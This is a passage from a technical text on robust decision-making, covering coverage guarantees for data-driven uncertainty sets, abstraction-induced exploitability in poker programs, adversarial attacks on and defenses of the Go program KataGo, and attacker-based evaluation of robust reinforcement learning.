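When records exist, the modeler can use them to choose the radius. Grand-Clément describes the resulting uncertainty set as containing the transition probabilities that are plausible given a dataset. *Coverage* is the probability that a set built this way contains the true model.

Let $D$ be the dataset, $U_D$ the set built from it, and $\pi_D$ and $v_D$ the minimax policy and its guaranteed value. Whenever the true model $u_0$ is in $U_D$, the theorem gives $J(\pi_D,u_0)\ge v_D$. Every dataset for which the set contains the truth is therefore a dataset for which the guarantee holds, and

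$$\Pr\big[J(\pi_D,u_0)\ge v_D\big]\ \ge\ \Pr\big[u_0\in U_D\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $1-\delta$ is the coverage that the modeler asked for. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves this for a broad class of models, including those with continuous states, with costs in place of returns. The probability refers to the datasets that could have arisen. A 95% guarantee means that the procedure fails for at most one dataset in twenty, and it puts no limit on the loss when it does fail.

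A planner who treats the data as exact gets a much weaker guarantee. Ramani constructs a small decision problem in which such a planner's cost estimate is at least as high as the real cost only half the time when the number of samples is odd, and at most three-quarters of the time when it is even.

The coverage statement assumes that the recorded transitions came from the process in which the policy will run. It also assumes that this process stayed the same while the records accumulated, and that the observations are independent of one another. In addition, there must be enough records for the set to be small enough to use. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a standard radius for the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation):

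$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ observations of the state and action in question. Suppose the courier's estimate of 0.1 comes from 4 breakdowns in 40 months without a service. For 95% coverage, the formula then admits breakdown probabilities up to 0.37. If the courier also has records of 40 serviced months without a breakdown, the formula admits probabilities up to 0.27 for a serviced van. Forty months of data cannot establish "never".

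The radius grows with the number of states. With ten states, two actions and six observations, it exceeds 2, the largest value the sum can take, so the set contains every distribution. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell make the standard sets less pessimistic by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. For the courier, this would bring back the assumption that a serviced van never breaks.

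Every distribution in a KL ball around the recorded frequencies also gives zero probability to outcomes that were not recorded, which limits the ball's coverage. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 observations. If it does not appear, the true distribution is outside the ball whatever the radius, so the coverage cannot exceed 63%. Ramani lists exact coverage results for total variation (with finitely many outcomes) and for the Wasserstein distance, but only an approximate one for the KL divergence.

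The Wasserstein result requires extreme outcomes to be sufficiently rare, and its formula for the radius contains constants that depend on how rare they are under the unknown distribution. If the uncertain quantity has $m$ components, with $m$ at least 3, the radius eventually shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$ as the number of samples $N$ grows. With ten components, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

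### Sets that need not contain the truth

The guarantee holds if the set contains the true model, but it can also hold if the set does not. The courier who never services falls short of the guaranteed return only if breakdowns are more frequent than the set allows. Suppose the courier starts by regarding all values of $p$ as equally likely and then updates on the 4 breakdowns in 40 months. The courier then believes with 95% probability that $p$ is below 0.21. An uncertainty set whose only member is $p=0.21$ almost certainly does not contain the true $p$. Yet never servicing returns about 52 at that value and more at any lower one, so the return is at least that high with 95% probability.

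What the courier wants here is known as the *percentile criterion*, which Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, a poster on the same work as the 2019 paper, credit to Delage and others in 2010:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Pr\big[J(\pi,u_0)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is now over the modeler's beliefs about $u_0$, given the data. One way to satisfy the constraint is to build a *credible region*, a set that contains the true kernel with probability $1-\delta$ according to those beliefs. But a credible region protects every policy at once, even though the modeler will use only one.

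Petrik and Russell's method, which they call RSVF, protects only the policy it recommends. For each state and action, the set needs just one distribution that is pessimistic enough about the value of the next state under that policy. The algorithm starts with a small set, finds the minimax policy, and checks whether the set is pessimistic enough for it. If not, the algorithm adjusts the set and solves the problem again. This loop may never end, in which case the modeler can use credible regions instead.

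In Petrik and Russell's simplest test, one action led to five possible states worth 1 to 5, and the aim was a bound that would be too high 5% of the time. The standard sets and the credible regions gave bounds that were never too high, so they were more cautious than the modeler had asked. The bounds from RSVF were too high 5% of the time, as intended. Petrik and Russell drew the true distribution from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so this result does not show how RSVF performs when the modeler starts from mistaken beliefs. On two complete decision problems, the standard RiverSwim benchmark and a model of population control, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the other robust methods, but again no method's bounds were ever too high.

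### Change after deployment

All these methods deal with estimation error, the gap between the records and the process that produced them. Li and colleagues write that if the policy will run in that same process, the modeler can choose a radius that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of observations. But they say the right radius is "not identified by $N$ alone" if a new season, a promotion or a failing supplier changes the process.

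Ramani separates the two in a bound on how much worse the robust policy can be than the best policy for the new conditions. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first goes to zero as the data grow and the radius shrinks. The second is proportional to the distance between the distribution that produced the data and the one in which the policy is used, so more data from the old distribution do not reduce it. The result requires that costs and dynamics change only gradually with the state and the disturbance.

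More data can shrink the set enough to exclude the true model. Suppose a fleet has records of 1,000 months without a service, with a breakdown in 10% of them. The formula that allowed probabilities up to 0.37 for a courier with 40 months of records allows them only up to 0.15 for the fleet. If the work moves to rougher roads and the true probability rises to 0.2, it falls outside the fleet's set, though the courier's wider set still contains it.

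## Poker: opponent moves left out of the solved game

The rules of a two-player game list everything the opponent may do, so the modeler needs neither data nor a radius, but the list can be far too long to compute with. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player may fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise, and a raise can be almost any whole number of chips up to the player's whole stack. In the format researchers use, each player starts with 20,000 chips and the *big blind*, a forced opening bet, is 100, so a player can have thousands of bet sizes to choose from in a single decision.

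The full, no-limit game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. The "limit" version, which fixes the size of every bet, has about $10^{14}$, and researchers essentially solved it in 2015. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) describes the no-limit game as still far from directly solvable. For almost twenty years, the leading programs therefore solved a smaller game, called an *abstraction*, and used its solution to play the real one.

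### Merged cards and missing bets

*Card abstraction* groups hands of similar strength and prospects, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. *Betting abstraction* keeps only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. A typical list of allowed moves is fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet every remaining chip ("all-in"). Brown and Sandholm write in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* that it is hard to know which bets to keep without solving the game, but nobody can solve the game without first dropping some.

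Both simplifications apply to both players, and applying them to the opponent damages the guarantee. Dropping some of the program's own bets can only lower the guaranteed value, but dropping the opponent's bets shrinks the uncertainty set. Merging the opponent's cards also shrinks it, because the opponent in the solved game cannot tell apart two hands that a real opponent can. A finer abstraction changes the game for both players, and Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that it can produce a more exploitable strategy even when it keeps every distinction the coarser one made.

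Real opponents make bets that are not on the list, and the program needs some response. The usual method was *action translation*, which treats the bet as one of the listed sizes nearby. Always choosing the nearest size makes a program very exploitable, as Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009) showed in *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets*, and choosing at random between neighboring sizes reduces the damage. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, derived what became the standard rule for this choice, the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*. If the opponent bets a fraction $x$ of the pot, and the nearest listed fractions are $A$ below and $B$ above, the program treats the bet as $A$ with probability

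$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. Suppose the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest listed options are no bet and a quarter of the pot. Then $x=0.2$, $A=0$ and $B=0.25$, so $f(x)=0.05/0.3=1/6$. One time in six, the program responds as though the opponent had bet nothing.

Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, describes how this affected Claudico, a program that lost an 80,000-hand match to four leading professionals. In one hand, translation mapped a raise to a smaller size. Claudico then folded, using a strategy for a pot in which it had invested about 7,000 chips, although it had invested close to 10,000. At the real pot size, it needed to win about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and it would have won about 33% of the time against the opponent's actual cards. In another hand,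 the opponent raised by slightly less than the smallest listed amount. The mapping had a 3% chance of treating this raise as a call, and it did. Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in about three-quarters of its stack.

Doug Polk, one of the professionals, later reviewed the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that both plays were reasonable for the pot sizes the program had used. Those pot sizes differed from the actual ones, and Polk considered this mismatch Claudico's biggest weakness.

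### Local best response

Two anecdotes are not enough to measure how much a program could lose, and nobody can compute the best response to a strategy in the full no-limit game. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) therefore built a substitute that needs little computation, called *local best response*. It plays ordinary hands against the program, with access to the program's strategy but not to its cards.

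The method keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the program might hold. At the start, all hands that don't conflict with the method's own cards are equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it involves no merging of cards. At its own turn the method compares its options as though nobody would bet again. For a raise of $a$ chips it computes

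$$U(a)=f\,P+(1-f)\big[\,w\,(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\,\big],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ the number of chips needed to call, $f$ the probability that the program folds to the raise, and $w$ the probability of beating the hands that do not fold. Folding is worth zero. The method takes the option with the highest value.

Its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability because it is a legal way to play, and the best possible opponent must win at least as much.

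The bound can be loose because local best response is greedy. A strategy that always calls loses about 50 big blinds a hand to its best opponent, who waits until all the cards are dealt and goes all-in when ahead. Local best response won only 34 with pot-sized and all-in bets, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling barred it from betting before the third round, it won 49.

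### What the test found

Poker results are usually measured in milli-big-blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all of which merged cards: two versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. They also tested a program that merged no cards but included only four options, which were fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), this program's strategy took up almost two terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute, even with stacks half the usual size.

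The table shows how much local best response won when it could bet only in the last two rounds. In the middle column, it used bet sizes from the program's own list, and in the last column, it chose among 56 sizes. The exact lists for Slumbot and Act1 were unknown, so their middle-column results use the four basic options, which such programs almost always include.

| Program | Cards | Listed bets only | 56 bet sizes |
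|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | merged | 4,743 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | merged | 4,789 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | merged | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | merged | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full cards | all distinct | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs would have lost far less to a worst-case opponent by folding every hand. Yet the matches among the top three programs of 2016 all ended with margins below 24. Matches between programs that share a weakness may never expose it.

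For the competition programs, most of the measured loss came from merged cards. Local best response won thousands from them using only listed bets, which need no translation. Allowing it extra bet sizes added little to its winnings or, because it chooses greedily, lowered them. Schmid's thesis blames translation for these losses, but the results for listed bets contradict that. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, isolated the effect of merging in a two-round version of the game small enough for exact calculation. After the first three public cards, each betting sequence has 1,286,792 distinguishable situations. Merging them into 200 groups gave an exploitability of 284, compared with 165 for 2,000 groups and 41 for 30,000.

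The full-cards program isolates the effect of missing bets. A true best response confined to the program's four options would win 90 from it. When local best response could choose among the other sizes, it won 2,403. When the program used a randomized form of translation, local best response still won 1,981, give or take 224. It won 1,849 with only five bet sizes instead of 56: the smallest legal bet, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

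The rules of poker permit all of these bets, but the game that the program's designers solved omits them, so losses to them fall outside the modeled set. A longer computation on the same four options could have removed at most the 90. Losses from merged cards arise partly for the same reason, since the solved game contains no opponent who can tell the merged hands apart. Both kinds of loss are hard to reduce together because memory used to keep cards distinct is not available for more bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling concluded that low exploitability would probably require a substantially different approach.

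### Solving the situation that arises

Two programs soon began computing a response to an unlisted bet during play, starting from the real pot, instead of translating the bet into a listed one. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving, where a *subgame* is the part of the game that remains after a given sequence of bets and public cards.

A subgame in poker cannot be solved alone, and a simpler game shows why. A coin lands heads or tails, and only Ann sees it. She can either sell the coin or ask Bob to guess how it landed. Selling gains her 0.50 if the coin is heads and loses her 0.50 if it is tails. If Bob guesses, Ann loses 1 when he is right and gains 1 when he is wrong. Bob should guess heads a quarter of the time, which leaves Ann no better off asking him than selling, whichever way the coin landed. If the two sale prices were swapped, he should guess heads three-quarters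 of the time. The rules and payoffs for guessing are the same in both versions, so Bob needs to know what Ann could have earned by selling.

The re-solving methods therefore add an artificial option to the subgame that lets the opponent, with each possible hand, decline to enter and take the value they could otherwise have got with that hand. A strategy that does well in this extended subgame gives the opponent little reason to have steered play into the subgame. When the values used for the option are right, re-solving cannot raise exploitability. For an unlisted bet, the program has only estimates of these values, so the strict guarantee no longer holds and the quality of the response depends on the estimates.

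The estimates worked well in practice. Brown and Sandholm let one player in the two-round game bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, while the other player's model omitted the three-quarter bet. Neither side merged any cards. Exploitability was 1,465 with the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which treats the missing bet as half the pot 43% of the time and as the full pot otherwise, and 119 with the best re-solving method. Their program Libratus re-solved from the third round onwards, and again after every later bet by the opponent. In January 2017 it beat four top specialists by 147 milli-big-blinds a hand over 120,000 hands.

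DeepStack re-solves at every decision, from the first round. Between decisions it stores only the probabilities of its own possible hands and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what that hand can expect to earn. Neither needs updating when the opponent bets, so no translation takes place. Because DeepStack cannot search to the end of the game early on, a neural network estimates the values beyond a certain depth. Moravčík and colleagues prove that exploitability stays below

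$$k_1\epsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the network's error, $T$ is the number of solving steps and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants of the game. The proof assumes that the search considers every legal action. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and all-in, and the paper acknowledges that this "voids the soundness property". An unlisted bet that has already happened gets an answer computed for the real pot, but the search still ignores most of the bets that might come later.

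DeepStack won 486 milli-big-blinds a hand, adjusted for luck, against 33 professionals. Local best response lost to it by at least 350 a hand in every setting. This is evidence of a large improvement, since the same method had won thousands a hand from older programs. But it does not prove that DeepStack's exploitability is low, because local best response also lost 536 a hand to the full-cards program when limited to four options, where a better opponent would have won 90. Moravčík and colleagues say the result does not show that DeepStack is flawless, only that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

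### Unlisted bets in current programs

Computing during play has since become the standard way to handle omitted moves. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) reduced the computation enough for a program to build and solve a new subgame after every opponent action, even early in the hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial program, GTO Wizard AI, that also computes its strategy in real time, for arbitrary bet sizes. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 milli-big-blinds a hand over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues put its exploitability close to zero, but a match cannot establish that. For example, Slumbot finished above Act1 in the 2016 competition, yet local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

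Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, train a neural network that treats bet size as continuous instead of choosing from a list. The network learns a mixture of bell curves and draws the size of each bet from it. After training against itself on a single graphics processor, it played about as well as the latest version of Slumbot. The number of curves still limits which mixtures of bets the program itself can play, and the same limit applies to the copy it trains against.

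### Outside the rules

Even an exact solution of the full game would guarantee its result only against opponents who follow the rules, under which neither player sees the other's private cards. Ganzfried describes a small game, due to Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen, that shows how much a player can lose if the opponent sees them. One player knows whether their hand will win or lose, each with probability one half, and may bet into a pot of 1. The opponent does not know, and must call or fold when facing a bet. If the bet is also 1, the equilibrium strategy is to bet every winning hand and half of the losing ones, which earns 0.75 on average however often the opponent calls. Against an opponent who can see the cards, and so folds to every winning hand and calls every bluff, the same strategy earns only 0.25 on average.

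At a table of three or more, players can also collude. In *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues study teams that coordinate against an opponent, and they call games with more than two players one of the field's main open problems. An equilibrium among three players guarantees only that no player gains by changing strategy alone, so the third player has no guarantee if the other two agree beforehand on how to play.

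## Go: failures inside the modeled game

The poker programs lost heavily to bets that their designers had left out of the solved game. Go programs, by contrast, train on the complete game. Two players take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 board or passing. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neither player has hidden information, and no abstraction removes moves, so the uncertainty set contains every opponent that the rules allow. Yet a program far stronger than any human lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat, because its designers had not actually solved the worst case.

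### An opponent trained against a frozen program

KataGo is a free Go program created by David Wu. Its neural network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and how likely each player is to win. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. KataGo learned by playing against itself (*self-play*), which trained the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the winner.

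Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, and used it in its own search to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An attacker that lost every game would learn little, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

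The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, then captured the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

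This *cyclic* attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. If the players take each color equally often, a minimax policy wins at least half its games against anyone. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won fewer than 3%, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

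People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

Exploitability compares a result with the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly, so not every defeat reveals it. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead. KataGo might have lost from there even with perfect play, whereas it should have won easily with nine extra stones of its own.

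### Three defenses

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small fraction of its self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from hand-written positions that contain circular groups. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defense and two others. The networks trained this way never lost to the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended program, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The further training used 8% as much computing power as the defense. Extra search helped the defender only partly. A KataGo network from May 2024 lost 56% of its games to another retrained attacker at 65,536 visits.

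Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, involving Go's "superko" rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The attacker set up situations in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of superko. It won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network receives the moves that the rule forbids as an input. The rule was therefore part of the modeled game, but KataGo had not learned its consequences in these positions.

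The second defense consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had not played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

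The nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack. At 4,096 visits the new attacker won 4% of games, whereas the cyclic attacker had won 97% against the undefended program. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. The defender also became weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. An exact solution would not have this drawback, because its guarantee covers every opponent.

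The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might judge whether a group is safe by local features, which can mislead when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, yet it lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits. In total, training that attacker took more than four times as much computing power as training the transformer. But the original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against the transformer, also beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play.

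Later networks appear more robust, but the published tests are easier. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic attacker, their network reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. They did not retrain the attacker against the new network, although retrained attackers had beaten the earlier defenses. KataGo itself now has transformer networks. The Go-analysis service AI Sensei reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but this does not measure resistance to a trained attacker. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used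 to misjudge, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".

### The opponents a program actually meets

Let $U$ be the set of all opponents that the rules permit, and let $\hat U$ be the smaller set of opponents that a program meets in training. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\min_{u\in U}J(\pi,u)\ \le\ \min_{u\in\hat U}J(\pi,u),$$

because the left-hand minimum runs over more opponents. Training can raise the right-hand side without raising the left. Against a copy of itself KataGo wins half its games, while against the worst permitted opponent it won at most 3%. No designer excluded the ring-building opponents from $U$. They were there throughout, and training did not find them.

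Some idealized forms of self-play do find an equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies, and in a two-player zero-sum game these averages approach an equilibrium. KataGo's training does not compute exact best responses, and KataGo always trains against an opponent that is about as strong as itself and chooses moves in the same way. A player that learns only to beat its latest version can also loop from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wang and colleagues found such a loop in Go, in which the cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

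Wu suggests that the network learned a test for "eyes" without learning its exception. Eyes are empty points that the opponent cannot fill, and a group that surrounds two of them is safe. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it, but in a group that forms a loop, such an eye may be real. Circular groups are rare in self-play, so training does little to teach the network this exception. Humans usually grasp it after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many variations in the size of the ring, the eyes and the neighboring groups. There are too many combinations to list by hand.

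Training against more varied opponents can make an agent harder to exploit. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, keeps a growing population of strategies and trains each new one to respond to a mixture of the others. League training also uses a population, and some of its members specialize in finding the others' weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both methods in the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing each agent and training an opponent to exploit it. Agents trained with either method were harder to exploit than the agent they had started from, but still exploitable.

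*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared training methods for a card game. Some agents still played fixed opponents in nearly 60% of their games late in training. These agents did best against four unfamiliar opponents: a random player, a hand-written program and two language models. They finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. None of the four unfamiliar opponents had trained to exploit them, so the first result measures performance against unfamiliar opponents, not against the worst opponent the game permits.

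### Approximate minimization in reinforcement learning

Robots that train against simulated disturbances have the same problem. The uncertainty set may contain every sensor error up to a size $\epsilon$, but nobody can check every rule an attacker might use to choose those errors over a long run. Researchers instead improve an attack by gradient steps, small changes in the direction that lowers the robot's return fastest, or train a second network as the attacker. Either search can stop at a *local minimum*, an attack that no small change improves even though a very different one would do far more damage.

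When an attacker gets stuck in training, the defender it is trained to beat looks robust. In the nine-round experiment in Go, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively poorly against the defenders they were trained to beat. The ninth attacker beat those defenders even when the defenders searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders were no more robust than the last one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck.

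Some researchers also weaken the attacker deliberately. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* notes that a simulated walker learns little when an unrestrained attacker keeps knocking it into positions from which it cannot recover. The paper penalizes the attacker for disturbing the walker when it is already close to falling. On a simulated running task, this gave higher and steadier returns than training without the penalty. But the uncertainty set still contains the harsh disturbances that the weakened attacker avoids, so success against that attacker does not establish worst-case performance.

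Another approach replaces the search with a bound. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy $\pi$ with $\pi^{wc}$, the behavior that results when the strongest permitted attacker tampers with its sensors. They prove that

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{wc})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[d_{TV}(\pi,\pi^{wc})\big],$$

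where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and the expectation is the average change in the policy's action probabilities over the states it visits. A policy whose actions hardly change under attack therefore cannot lose much.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies the average change by $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, while no two returns can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the average change is below 1%. To make such bounds usable in training, Andam and colleagues drop some terms and estimate the largest reward from recorded runs. They acknowledge that the resulting policy may violate the intended limit on its losses, so they also test it against trained attackers.

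### Tests with thousands of attackers

Andam and colleagues tested each training method on each simulated robot against 2,328 attackers, whereas earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216. The attackers came from three algorithms, each run with hundreds of different settings, and each attacker played 1,000 episodes. Evaluating eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 processor-hours.

Some policies that performed well without an attacker did far worse under attack. WocaR-RL, a method that favors actions with good estimated worst-case outcomes, earned a return of 6,403 on a two-legged walker without attacks and 185 under the most damaging type of attack. Adding a penalty for changing actions when the sensor readings change reduced the return without attacks to 4,800 but raised the return under attack to 4,444.

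The variety of attackers mattered as well as the number. One of the new methods scored 3,108 on the walker against one algorithm's attackers and 1,603 against another's, though results varied widely between runs. A tester who used only the weaker algorithm would have reported a worst-case score almost twice as high as the lower one.

Even this evaluation gives only an upper limit on the true worst-case return. The 2,328 attackers are variations on three algorithms, so they may all miss the same weakness. Andam and colleagues also chose which trained policies to report partly by how well they survived the attacks, which tends to make the reported results better than a typical policy's. Every attacker stayed within the stated $\epsilon$, so the test doesn't measure robustness to larger errors.

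Failed attacks are more informative if the tester reports how much effort went into them. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing power needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on this number. For the defender from the nine rounds, playing at 512 visits, the upper limit for an 81% win rate is about 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. No experiment can establish a lower limit, because someone may find a way to train an attacker with less computing power.

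### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

An investigator classifies a loss by comparing what happened with the written formulation. In Go, a program can replay the game and check that each move was legal. If a robot acted on wrong sensor readings, the investigator compares the readings with the robot's true states, where those were recorded, and checks whether any error exceeded $\epsilon$.

Unknown probabilities are harder to check. If a serviced van breaks down, the courier's set was wrong, because every kernel in it gave that a probability of zero. But suppose an unserviced van breaks down five times in ten months of use, when the set allows a monthly probability of up to 0.3. A van with a probability of exactly 0.3 would break down at least that often about 15% of the time, so the record doesn't show whether the set was wrong. Fifty breakdowns in a hundred such months would show that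 it was, because at 0.3 that many would occur less than once in ten thousand times.

The investigator also needs to know the exact version of the rules to tell whether a failure was inside the set. KataGo lost to the early-passing trick under the scoring rules it had trained with, which count every stone left on the board, so that failure was inside the set. Human players would normally agree that the attacker's stranded stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would then have won. If KataGo had trained under the human convention and competed under the computer rules, the same loss would have been outside the set.

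The remedy for a failure inside the uncertainty set is better optimization, through stronger and more varied attackers, more search, or a training method that comes closer to an equilibrium. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a less resource-intensive method that searches for varied situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. Adding circular positions to KataGo's training also changes only the optimization, because the rules already allowed those positions.

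Fixing a failure outside the set requires a different model. More computation would have helped little with the poker program whose model included only four options. Its designers would have had to add the missing bets and solve the larger game. They would then have depended on the solver to find the worst case among the new bets, as KataGo's designers depended on self-play.

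## Disturbances of a kind the set leaves out

The poker programs faced bets missing from their models, but a robot can face a different kind of disturbance from the ones its engineers modeled. They may prepare it for wrong sensor readings and then find that its motors are weak, its load is heavy or the floor is slippery. Theorems about sensor errors don't cover these cases, so engineers can find out only by experiment whether the preparation helps, does nothing or makes matters worse.

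### Where a disturbance can enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by where they enter the interaction between a policy and its environment. A disturbance may corrupt the policy's observations, alter its actions or change the transition kernel. A false reward can also mislead an agent, but only during training, because a trained policy does not use rewards. Disturbances may occur at every step, once per episode or at irregular times.

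In the earlier notation, the full uncertainty set is a product with one factor for each channel:

$$U=U_{\text{readings}}\times U_{\text{actions}}\times U_{\text{dynamics}}.$$

If a designer specifies only sensor errors, the uncertainty set contains no environments with other kinds of disturbance. A weak motor therefore puts the real environment outside the set, however large the permitted sensor errors are.

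Suppose a robot at a fork earns 1 for turning towards a lit lamp. Its camera reports $+1$ if the lamp is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left, and the robot pushes in that direction with a force of 1. A wind with a force of up to 0.9 can slow the robot but never turn it back, so its guaranteed value over all such winds is 1. If a fault reverses the camera's sign, the robot earns 0 every time.

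A system that tolerates two disturbances separately may not tolerate them together. A cart that can absorb an unexpected force of 10 newtons will survive a 6-newton gust or a motor that falls 6 newtons short, but it may not survive both at once.

### Pushes that keep coming from the same side

Most research on robust reinforcement learning limits the size of a disturbance at each step and lets its direction change freely. An attacker may then blow hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next, which real wind rarely does. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, they require

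$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon,$$

with $\bar\epsilon$ usually a fifth of $\epsilon$. Pushes that alternate between left and right largely cancel, while steady pushes from one side add up.

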